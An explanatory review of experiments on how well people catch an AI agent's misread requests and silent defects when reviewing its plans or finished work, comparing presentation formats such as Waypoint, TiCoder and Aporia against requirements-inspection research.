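The 52% result is weaker evidence about approval than it first appears. The researchers had checked the plans by hand, so most choices were between two usable plans, and telling good from slightly better is harder than spotting a serious mistake. Participants could reject a plainly incorrect plan, since the attention checks included pairs with one and only seven people failed the checks. Participants also carried out the plans themselves, whereas a user who approves an agent's plan leaves that work to the agent. The goal was always clear, because each question had one right answer. The study does show that people can read a plan, form a preference and still have little idea of how well it will work.

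### Explanations and planted mistakes

An explanation might make up for some of this. When Chen and colleagues added explanations to GPT-4o's plans, participants judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly instead of 1.52, a statistically significant gain, while their trust in the planner hardly changed. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and included in each one whether the plan was right, which participants read before deciding. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball. Participants still got 12% of the decisions wrong with the answer in front of them, which is more surprising than the gain. An agent that has misread a request couldn't provide this kind of help, because it would judge the plan by its own misreading.

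*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared features that make people stop and think before they continue, known as cognitive forcing functions. The study had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. The researchers designed the errors to look like plausible results of misunderstanding the task or reasoning incompletely.

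One task asked for a report on user reviews of a productivity app, with insights to guide the product team. Many reviews complained that notes did not sync or reminders vanished. The fifth of the plan's six steps was to "emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements", so the draft described a popular app with a few minor problems. As in the mailing-list case, the plan is coherent and the draft follows it, but the report would mislead the product team. The other two errors, a missing step and some irrelevant ones, are less like misread requests.

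Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then picked a step and identified the assumptions behind it, choosing from suggested answers or writing their own. A second group chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

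People who had named assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who had answered the what-if question missed the most. That was the only statistically significant difference between groups, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise works better than an ordinary review. It gives limited support to the advice to check a plan's assumptions, but GPT-4o had prepared the suggested assumptions in advance. In everyday use, a person or tool would first have to identify them. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce the number of errors they missed.

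Ghosh and colleagues showed participants the finished draft together with the plan, so nobody had to judge the plan by itself. In separate interviews with 12 people, four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. Many people, then, prefer to look at the result when there is one. A participant who spotted that the report was one-sided may have noticed this in the draft without seeing what was wrong with step five of the plan.

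No experiment from 2026 has come to light in which researchers plant a misreading in an agent's plan, ask people to approve the plan before anything runs, and count how many catch the misreading. To run one on the mailing-list case, researchers could tell participants that the shop wants to stop paying for emails to people who never buy, and let them type the request in their own words. Some participants would get the 90-day plan and others a plan based on purchases. Because people also reject sound plans, researchers would have to calculate d from the difference between the two groups' rejection rates. Software researchers have long run roughly similar experiments on requirements documents written by people, planting defects and counting how many the reviewers find.

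## Experiments on similar review tasks

Researchers have also tested people on two tasks that resemble approving an agent's plan. One is inspecting requirements documents written by other people, using only the text. The other is checking an agent's finished work, which is relevant to Böckeler's preference for reviewing code over documents.

### Inspecting requirements documents

A requirements document, like an agent's spec, sets out what planned software must do. In the kind of inspection Fagan proposed in 1976, several people read the document separately, list the faults they find and then meet to combine their lists. Experimenters compare these lists with the faults they already know about, and the detection rate is the share of those known faults that the readers found.

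In ad hoc reading, inspectors get no guidance and rely on their own experience. In checklist reading, they all get the same questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In scenario-based reading, each inspector follows a different procedure, aimed at one class of fault or written from one person's point of view. For the mailing-list spec, a checklist might include the question "Does every term have a definition?", and "has not logged in for 90 days" would pass. An inspector following a scenario might instead have to invent a few customers and work out which ones the system would delete. This could expose the problem with the login rule if one of the invented customers orders by phone.

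Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared the three methods with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students attended two 75-minute lectures and practised on a specification for lifts. They then inspected a 24-page specification for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known faults, and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control, which had 26. They had two hours to read each document alone and up to two more for the team meeting. In scenario teams, each member followed a procedure for finding inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. Teams that began with scenarios also used them for the second document, because the researchers feared the training would affect any later unguided reading.

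The scenario teams found 51% of the known faults, compared with 35% for the other teams. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent. There, the scenario teams found 38% and the others found 21%. The table shows the average share of known faults that a team found.

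| Reviewers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Each figure for the professionals comes from only two teams. The professionals' lower rates don't necessarily mean that students are better inspectors, since much of each document was in a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

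Checklists, the industry's usual method, worked no better than giving reviewers no guidance. The meetings didn't help either. Teams found a few new faults in them but failed to record some that a member had found alone, and on average they lost slightly more faults than they gained. If plan reviews work the same way, a meeting to go through an agent's plan would add little to what people notice when reading it alone.

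Attempts to confirm the advantage of scenarios had mixed results. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio) used materials supplied by the original researchers and found no evidence that scenarios helped. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarised nine experiments, including the original and the one at Lucent. Five favoured scenario-based reading, two found no advantage and one was inconclusive. The ninth compared two versions of the method, and the inspectors with more detailed instructions took longer and reported fewer possible faults.

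Regnell and colleagues also describe a statistical analysis of why the results differed. The original experiment and the one at Lucent, both American, had the most similar results. This may be because their inspectors were more familiar with the notation, or because cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones, but the data could not test either explanation. The explanation about cars is plausible because someone who has driven with cruise control knows what it should do without looking it up in the document.

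*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined experiments on a variant in which inspectors read as, for example, a user, a designer or a tester. On requirements documents, teams using this variant did better than ad hoc teams but worse than checklist teams. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. These findings and the failed replications give little basis for promising that a particular way of reading will catch many more errors in an agent's plan.

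The experiments agree better on how much inspectors miss. In their own experiment, Regnell and colleagues had 30 students each read one document alone, for either a cash machine or a parking garage. Each document was 16 or 17 pages long and had about 30 known faults. The average reader found just under a quarter of them. Even together, the 15 readers of each document missed five of the known faults in one and six in the other.

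Basili, Green and colleagues expected readers with different perspectives to together cover more of a document. But in the experiment by Regnell and colleagues, the students reading as users, designers and testers mostly found the same faults. This may be because a student told to read as a user of a cash machine knows no more than the other students about what the bank wants.

### How far inspections resemble plan review

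The inspectors were trained, had hours set aside, and knew their task was to find faults. The documents contained roughly one to two known faults per page. Someone reviewing a reliable agent's plans has no such warning and may well catch a smaller share of the faults. On the other hand, an agent's plan is usually much shorter than 24 pages, and its reader often wrote the request and can compare the plan with it. The inspectors had no request of their own to check against and no stake in the system.

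Some experimenters planted the faults. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, gave nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults. Porter and colleagues planted none and used a list of faults that were already in the documents or had arisen when the documents were adapted. In either case, inspectors got credit only for faults on the experimenters' list. Regnell and colleagues counted other reports as false positives, though they acknowledged that some might have been real defects. For example, an inspector who asked how an ambulance would get out of the parking garage might have received no credit.

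The experiments are a poor guide to missing requirements. Porter and Votta distinguished faults of omission, where a document leaves out important information, from faults of commission, where it contains incorrect, redundant or ambiguous information. Their detection rates combine the two, so they don't show which kind inspectors miss more often. CMCrossroads' *Inspecting Requirements*, a guide for practitioners, describes missing requirements as "among the hardest errors to detect" because they are invisible. This is a sensible opinion, but not a measurement. The guide recommends walking through test cases or usage scenarios to check for missing functions.

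These experiments also included only omissions that the researchers had been able to find. Often, something else in the document might point to the gap, such as an output that no function produces. In the mailing-list case, nothing in the document points to the missing safety recalls.

Albayrak and Carver (2014) studied 69 professional developers in three Turkish companies and found that those with degrees related to software engineering were less effective than the others at inspecting requirements. This repeated the main result of an earlier study. It is evidence against assuming that the most technically qualified person is the best judge of what a spec should require, though it doesn't show that people who aren't developers would do even better.

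### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of its actions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the errors included one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. The aquarium task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

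Participants could not have discovered the estimated price by reading the plan, because the agent estimated it only after its search failed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many assumptions arise at decision points that nobody can predict during planning. Participants' goals also became more specific as they watched. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. They had probably not considered which price to use when they approved the plan.

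The second study compared summaries of finished tasks, including a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and what the researchers called a specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of the flawed answers with the flowchart, 52% with the short text, and 65% with the specification. Each format was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

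Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They judged the work by whether the steps made sense even though they had the answer and the evidence in front of them, whereas a person approving a plan has little besides the steps to judge by.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification format. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and a version of the ordinary log for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

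Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary log. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary log. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance.

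Confidence rose most among participants who accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The ticks may have contributed, because the interface showed one whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even wrongly. In the cost model, the new interface reduced R without raising d. It may also have increased A, since people who are surer of a wrong answer have less reason to check it again, but the researchers didn't measure later checks.

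### Silent errors in working code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied finished work that people could run. A coding agent wrote short Python functions for 36 participants, who each completed six tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, and the checks passed.

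Participants could reopen a brief with all the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass checks before they could move on, so they could hardly overlook an obvious defect. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks, each of which had 11 or 12 attempts.

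| Task | Correct behaviour | What the agent's code did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room timetable | Keep back-to-back classes separate | Merged them | 8% |
| Attendance | List a member in every class attended | Dropped members from their later classes | 25% |
| Machine status | Use the latest reading | Used the first reading in the file | 33% |
| Waiting list | Use a member's earliest request | Used the first request in the file | 45% |
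| Class tags | Treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same | Separated them again while sorting | 50% |
| Billing | Subtract refunds | Ignored refunds | 75% |

Several of these defects resemble a misread request. The waiting-list code, like the 90-day plan, follows a clear rule that works smoothly but is the wrong one. However, the brief stated what the code had to do, so participants could check it against a better standard than the word "inactive" would give a reviewer.

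In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than accept the code because the checks had passed. They ran an example, for instance, or asked the agent to check its work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. In two other cases, they fixed the defect without a targeted test.

Most failures happened because participants didn't test the right thing. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the problem, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a participant had to suspect that the agent had mishandled refunds. One participant who relied on the existing checks said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

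In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though part of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

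After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their confidence barely changed. They did extra checks about as often as before but were better at recognising a defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The feedback may also have helped by showing them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. Still, it fits Bainbridge's point about operators who stop monitoring a system well once it has worked acceptably, and suggests this might happen after a single success.

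### Are results easier to review than plans?

People caught 54% of the web agent's wrong answers and fixed 39% of the silent code defects, while only one in nine repaired the currency plan in He and colleagues' experiment. These rates favour reviewing results over reviewing plans, but the tasks, participants and definitions of success differed, and none of these researchers showed one group a mistake in a plan and another group the same mistake in finished work.

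The case for reviewing results is strongest when an error causes a visible failure. A program can crash or fail a check, but a reviewer has to find the same flaw in a plan by reading it. Results also contain decisions that the agent had not yet made when it wrote the plan, such as the estimated youth price.

Reviewing finished work has a less certain advantage over reviewing the plan when the agent has correctly followed a wrong rule. Running the work helps only if the reviewer chooses a test that reveals the error, which takes much the same insight as spotting it in the plan. A retailer who thinks of the woman who orders by phone could check whether she is still on the mailing list, but the same thought would have revealed the problem with the 90-day rule before the agent started. Finished work has an advantage if it shows the retailer her name, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*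 usually had to come up with such cases themselves.

Reviewing the result also means waiting until the agent has acted, unless the agent can first show part of the result, such as the names it is about to delete. Even a concrete preview helps only if the reader recognises what is wrong with it. In He and colleagues' study, most participants who supervised the Japan booking still ended up with the wrong trip.

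## Experiments on presenting plans differently

An agent could also write its plan so that the risky parts are easier to notice. Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint to do this and compared it with the ordinary plan modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A Waypoint plan opens with the expected result, what the plan leaves out, and which sources the agent inspected or could not reach. The agent must label its assumptions and state the basis for each one, which can be evidence in the project's files, a named outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. If the files don't support an assumption, the agent must link it to a later check or state what happens if it is wrong. For important choices, the plan gives the reason and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria. Some include a command to test them, and the rest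 are marked for a person to judge. Code-level detail is hidden until the reader opens it.

In this format, the plan for the mailing list might include the following:

> Assumption 1: "Inactive" means no login for 90 days. I have no evidence for this. If it is wrong, the job will remove customers who still buy.  
> Decision 1: The job selects customers by last login. I rejected last purchase because phone orders are in a separate table.  
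> Done when a query for customers with no login in 90 days returns no rows.

A retailer would probably catch the mistake here, because the assumption is stated separately instead of buried in a database query, and the rejected alternative happens to be what they wanted. But this only works if the agent recognises that it has made an assumption. Waypoint has the agent reread its draft for unstated premises, but an agent that takes "inactive" to mean "not logging in" may not recognise that as a premise. It might also cite the login column in the database as evidence, though the column's existence doesn't show what the retailer meant. The acceptance criterion wouldn't catch the mistake either, because the wrong deletion would meet it.

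Reviewers can comment on any passage, edit the text, change the criteria, or reject an assumption or decision. Waypoint treats anything they don't reject as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this to spare people repeated confirmations they would soon click through, but the record looks the same whether the retailer considered assumption 1 or never read it.

### The Waypoint trial

Sixteen developers took part, most of them with five years' experience or less. Each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode, and the order varied. Half used Claude Code and half Codex. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code none of the developers knew. One ticket (a written work request) described a trash folder from which users could restore deleted bookmarks, and the other described a way to arrange and pin bookmarks within a list. Participants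 reviewed and revised each plan until they thought the agent could carry it out reliably by itself.

Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary plan modes, including the time the agents spent revising. Felder and colleagues counted everything participants asked for, said or changed, counting each request separately when a message contained several.

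| Purpose of the intervention | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Approve a particular passage | 8 | 0 |
| Constrain how to build the feature | 6 | 7 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
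| Total | 83 | 54 |

With Waypoint, participants spent less of their effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to verify it. They gave almost all of their input as comments and edited the text of a plan directly only twice. One participant liked not having to copy passages into the chat to discuss them.

Some of the increase may reflect the longer review. Developers averaged about 2.9 interventions per ten minutes with Waypoint and 4.1 without it. For required behaviour and verification together, the rates were close, at 1.2 with Waypoint and 1.0 without. Developers who spent another ten minutes on an ordinary plan might therefore have raised nearly as many of these points. But the Waypoint format may have kept them reading, and in practice few people add ten minutes to a review for no reason. In seven of the 32 sessions, participants made no intervention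 that the researchers could code, even though they knew they were in a study of plan review.

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. They also trusted the tool more and felt more in control. In a direct comparison, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, greater trust and a stronger sense of understanding without a measured gain in comprehension are a little worrying, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found higher confidence among people who had accepted wrong answers in their redesigned interface.

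### Why more comments need not mean more misreadings caught

Felder and colleagues planted no misreadings, so nobody knows how many there were to find, and there may have been very few. They chose tickets with clear requirements, and each ticket included a numbered list, a list of exclusions and acceptance criteria. Even when agents built the features without a plan, all 16 results passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. A vaguer ticket, such as one that said only "let people get deleted bookmarks back", would have been a harder test of review.

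The 15 interventions on required behaviour also mix corrections with new requests. One participant asked for bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days and for the screen to show how many days were left. The ticket had made automatic clean-up optional, so the agent had not misread anything. Prompting such additions is useful, but it isn't the same as helping people notice that the agent has the wrong goal. Participants thought Waypoint plans were better at raising things they had missed, and a retailer prompted in the same way might remember the safety recalls.

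Waypoint also changed how the agent researched and wrote the plan, as well as how people reviewed it, and participants first watched a tutorial on its features. The trial therefore can't show whether the labelled assumptions helped, or whether being able to comment on a passage would have been enough.

The cost model gives a rough estimate of how much Waypoint would have to improve detection to make up for the 9.8 minutes it added to R. If the agent misreads one request in four and catching a misreading early saves 120 minutes, d has to rise by about 33 percentage points, for example from 10% to 43%. If a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to repair, about four points are enough. Participants' preferences were consistent with this. Fourteen of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one would have used the faster plan mode for a small bug fix.

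### Editable assumptions

An older experiment did include known errors. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python six questions to answer with GPT-4 Turbo. They chose and altered the datasets so that the model failed in all ten trial runs on each system. One question was to find the top five highly rated Nivea products, and the model overlooked the brand's sub-brands. This is much like a misread request, because the model gives a tidy answer about a narrower group of products than the user meant.

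Participants used each of three systems for two questions. One was a chat that listed the model's assumptions but didn't let users edit them. Another showed editable assumptions about each column of data, followed by an editable plan and then the code. The third worked through the analysis in small steps, with editable assumptions before each piece of code. The researchers told participants that they were responsible for finding the model's mistakes.

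In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while an error remained, and the researcher had to give a hint. This happened in 13 of 36 attempts with the chat, 10 of 36 with the full plan and 8 of 36 with the small steps. Participants thus needed fewer hints with the two systems that had editable assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their impressions differed more clearly, as they felt more in control with both editable systems and found the results easier to verify. Kazemitabaar and colleagues caution that these are reports of perceived control.

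One participant said that being able to edit assumptions made them more critical, whereas with the fixed list they would "just go with it". Another spotted a problem because the system displayed statistics beside the assumptions. The question was about Korean dramas with only one genre, and the genre column listed some as "Unknown". A similar display could have shown the retailer that a third of their customers had no login date, which is easier to react to than the words "last login".

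If users changed an early assumption, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits. Some participants avoided making corrections for this reason, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small change. A reviewer who notices the 90-day rule after an hour of commenting on backups and logging might similarly be tempted to leave it alone.

### Plans that people revise during the work

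Several newer systems don't rely on one decision at the start. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in April 2026) describes an agent that writes its plan inside a researcher's project document. The user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run the steps one at a time, correct the results and change the rest of the plan.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat assistant on open questions from their own projects, so they knew what they wanted better than participants working on someone else's request. They rated Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use, but no more useful. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and left most of the others unchanged. Feng and colleagues did not check whether any of those steps rested on a misunderstanding. Unlike Cocoa, the chat assistant had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the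 benefit of having a plan from the benefit of revising it midway.

The participants' comments suggest why revising midway might help. One participant looked at the papers the agent had found, realised they wanted papers from particular venues, and ran the search again. They could have specified the venues in the plan beforehand, but seeing the results evidently reminded them. The retailer could likewise run only the step that selects customers and correct the rule after reading the names.

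*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. When something goes wrong, the user can edit the remaining steps, type a correction or mark the right spot on a screenshot. Plover then revises only the steps not yet taken. Working alone, the agent fell short on 26 of 38 difficult tasks. With a person's help, it did better on 23 of those and fully completed 17, with about two interventions per task.

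As *Task-State Governance* (2026) points out, that person was Plover's first author, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical user would achieve. The tasks had also already failed once, so the helper knew there was something to look for. The experiment shows how easily an expert can repair an error after finding it. In the cost model this affects S, because a mistake that can be fixed midway with two quick corrections does less harm if a reviewer misses it in the plan. The experiment provides little evidence about d. In the preliminary study for Plover, most of the six participants had trouble judging whether the agent was making progress at all.

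Showing the work as a structure may also help with some errors more than others. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a workflow view for reviewing an agent's finished runs. People with the workflow view remembered more of the agent's main steps. The view helped more clearly with an error that was visible in the structure than with one where the agent had treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. The mistake with the 90-day rule is of the second kind. A chart with the boxes "find inactive customers", "save a copy" and "delete" would look right, because the mistake is inside the first box.

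### Confirming examples instead of prose

A system can ask the user about a particular case instead of describing its interpretation of the request. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, TiCoder. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request and some tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder shows the user a test and asks whether it is right, then discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer.

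To get the most from each question, TiCoder prefers tests that divide the candidates evenly. If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is:

> score = min(a, b) / max(a, b)

A test that splits the programs in half scores 1, and one on which they all agree scores 0.

Suppose the retailer's agent considered four meanings of "inactive" and described three customers. The table shows what each rule would do with them.

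| Customer | No login for 90 days | No login for a year | No purchase for a year | No login for 90 days and no purchase for a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in an order every month, never logs in | Remove | Remove | Keep | Keep | 1 |
| Logs in every week, never buys | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep | 1/3 |
| Neither logged in nor bought for two years | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove | 0 |

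The agent would ask about the phone customer first. The retailer would say "keep", which rules out both login rules. The two remaining rules disagree about the customer who only browses, so the question about that customer now scores 1. When the retailer answers "remove", only the rule they meant is left, and they have answered two easy questions without having to read a plan.

However, the agent has to think of the purchase rule itself. If its candidates were 60, 90 and 180 days without a login, all three would remove the phone customer, so that example would score 0. The agent would instead ask about someone who last logged in 75 days ago, and the retailer would be helping to adjust the wrong rule. The safety recalls would not come up in any of these examples either, since none of the rules takes them into account.

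Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers. For each of three short programming tasks, participants had to decide which, if any, of five suggested programs was correct. They answered correctly 40% of the time when they saw only the programs, and 84% of the time when they first approved or rejected two tests. When they instead typed the expected output themselves, they were correct 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no tests. Participants reported less mental effort with either version of the method, and neither made them slower overall.

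These gains are much larger than those from any of the plan formats, but each figure is based on only 15 attempts. Correct answers also removed one or two wrong programs from the list, which made the remaining choice easier. The tasks were small functions with an exact description, which most requests to an agent lack, and the researchers answered any questions about it.

In one task, participants did better at approving a correct example than at producing one. They had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Some of those who approved 0 might also have approved 3, as Fakhoury and colleagues note. However, everyone rejected both proposed answers in another task, where both were wrong, so people weren't simply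 agreeing with whatever they saw. In this system, a mistaken answer discards every correct program.

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer work has developed the idea. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a feature, five at a time, with arguments for both answers. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each one. In the paper's example, a man is building a website for reviewing conference papers. The assistant asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and the question reminds him that he wants to hide authors' names from reviewers too. In a conventional plan, the agent's choice to hide only the reviewers' names would have been one sentence in a long document. He also remembers that administrators should see everything and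 adds this himself, since the assistant had not asked about it.

Fourteen programmers used Aporia and an ordinary planning agent to add features to an existing project. With Aporia, their understanding of the feature matched the finished code more closely. This is better evidence than a rise in confidence because the researchers compared what people believed with what the code did. Aporia would probably have helped the retailer, who can object to the 90-day rule only if they know about it. The study doesn't report how often people catch planted misreadings. Participants found Aporia's questions most useful when the questions fitted their own thinking about the feature, and an agent that has misunderstood the goal may have trouble asking such questions.

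### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

All of these formats show people the agent's interpretation, or questions based on it, before they write down their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested the reverse order, among other ways of making people think. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and explanations, and correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time.

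Some participants saw the AI's suggestion right away. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or first make their own choice, which they could then change. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the three other designs combined, those figures were 48% and 27%. Participants with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so even the slower designs left many participants worse off than if they had worked alone.

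The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a simple delay. None of them improved results over the full set of questions, which included those where the AI was right.

Participants found the three designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. On average, they also liked and trusted the designs slightly less, but these differences were significant only among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its approval screen by user ratings could therefore end up with the one that helps reviewers catch the fewest mistakes.

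The method is harder to apply to plans, because few users could draft a technical plan before reading the agent's. Ghosh and colleagues had participants question a plan's assumptions only after they had seen and rated it. But a user could answer one question about the goal beforehand. If the approval screen first asked the retailer who should come off the list, they might type "anyone who hasn't bought anything for a year", and the 90-day rule would look wrong as soon as the plan appeared. Asking before the agent starts planning would be even more useful, because the agent could then work from that answer instead of the word "inactive".

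## What developers say they do with plans

In the experiments, researchers gave people plans to review. At work, developers decide for themselves how much of a plan to read, and many say they read little. Before designing Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners from their own professional networks for 30 to 45 minutes each. Nine worked at large software companies and the tenth was a student. Six described skimming plans, capping the time they spent on them or simply passing them through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the code line by line. Another read at most one page before accepting a plan.

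Five of the ten developers had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or meant to inspect the result instead. In the cost model, they were assuming that S is small and A is zero. That assumption didn't always hold. The developer who stopped after one page said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

That person knew skipping the section had done harm because it caused trouble later. We can't learn from interviews how many misreadings passed unnoticed. If the retailer skims the 90-day plan, approves it and never hears from the woman who orders by phone, they will tell an interviewer that skimming works fine. A careful reader can't report what they missed either, so we can't estimate d from these accounts. Six out of ten is also a poor guide to how common skimming is, because of how Felder and colleagues found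 their interviewees. Some of the other four may have skimmed too and preferred not to say so.

One interviewee said the agent asked for confirmation so often that they had stopped talking plans through and just answered "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Anthropic suspects that approving individual commands can become habitual. This account suggests that the same can happen with plans, though it comes from only one person.

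Developers also choose which tasks get a plan. Felder's interviewees often gave small changes to the agent without a plan, and planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. One had tried working without plans and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Of the 16 developers in the later Waypoint trial, eight used a plan mode often or always, two sometimes, and six rarely or never.

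### How much there is to read

Developers skim plans partly because they are long. Kiro turned Böckeler's small bug into 16 acceptance criteria. She quotes one user story that asked for a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", which gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. Spec Kit produced eight files for a modest feature, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. She never finished building the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI-assisted coding in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output.

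A developer at the software consultancy Scott Logic recorded figures from a trial of Spec Kit in November 2025. The developer removed a feature for managing race tracks, about 1,000 lines of code, from their own go-kart app and used Spec Kit to rebuild it in two parts. These are the figures for the first part.

| Output | Lines | Time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution (the project's principles) | 161 | 5 minutes |
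| Specification, with the agent's check of it | 230 | 15 minutes |
| Plan and supporting documents | 2,067 | 2 hours |
| All documents, including the task list | 2,577 | about 3 hours |
| Code | 689 | 30 minutes |

One of the planning documents used 444 lines to describe a single piece of the program, about four times the length of the piece itself. The developer wasn't sure whether users were supposed to review these documents. The second part, which added location features, had another 2,262 lines of documents for about 300 lines of code.

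With their usual method of short prompts and small steps, the developer got about 1,000 lines of code and spent 24 minutes reviewing and testing it. They had already built the feature once, so they knew exactly what to ask for and would recognise a wrong result immediately. A plan helps least in that situation, so the comparison favours the quick method.

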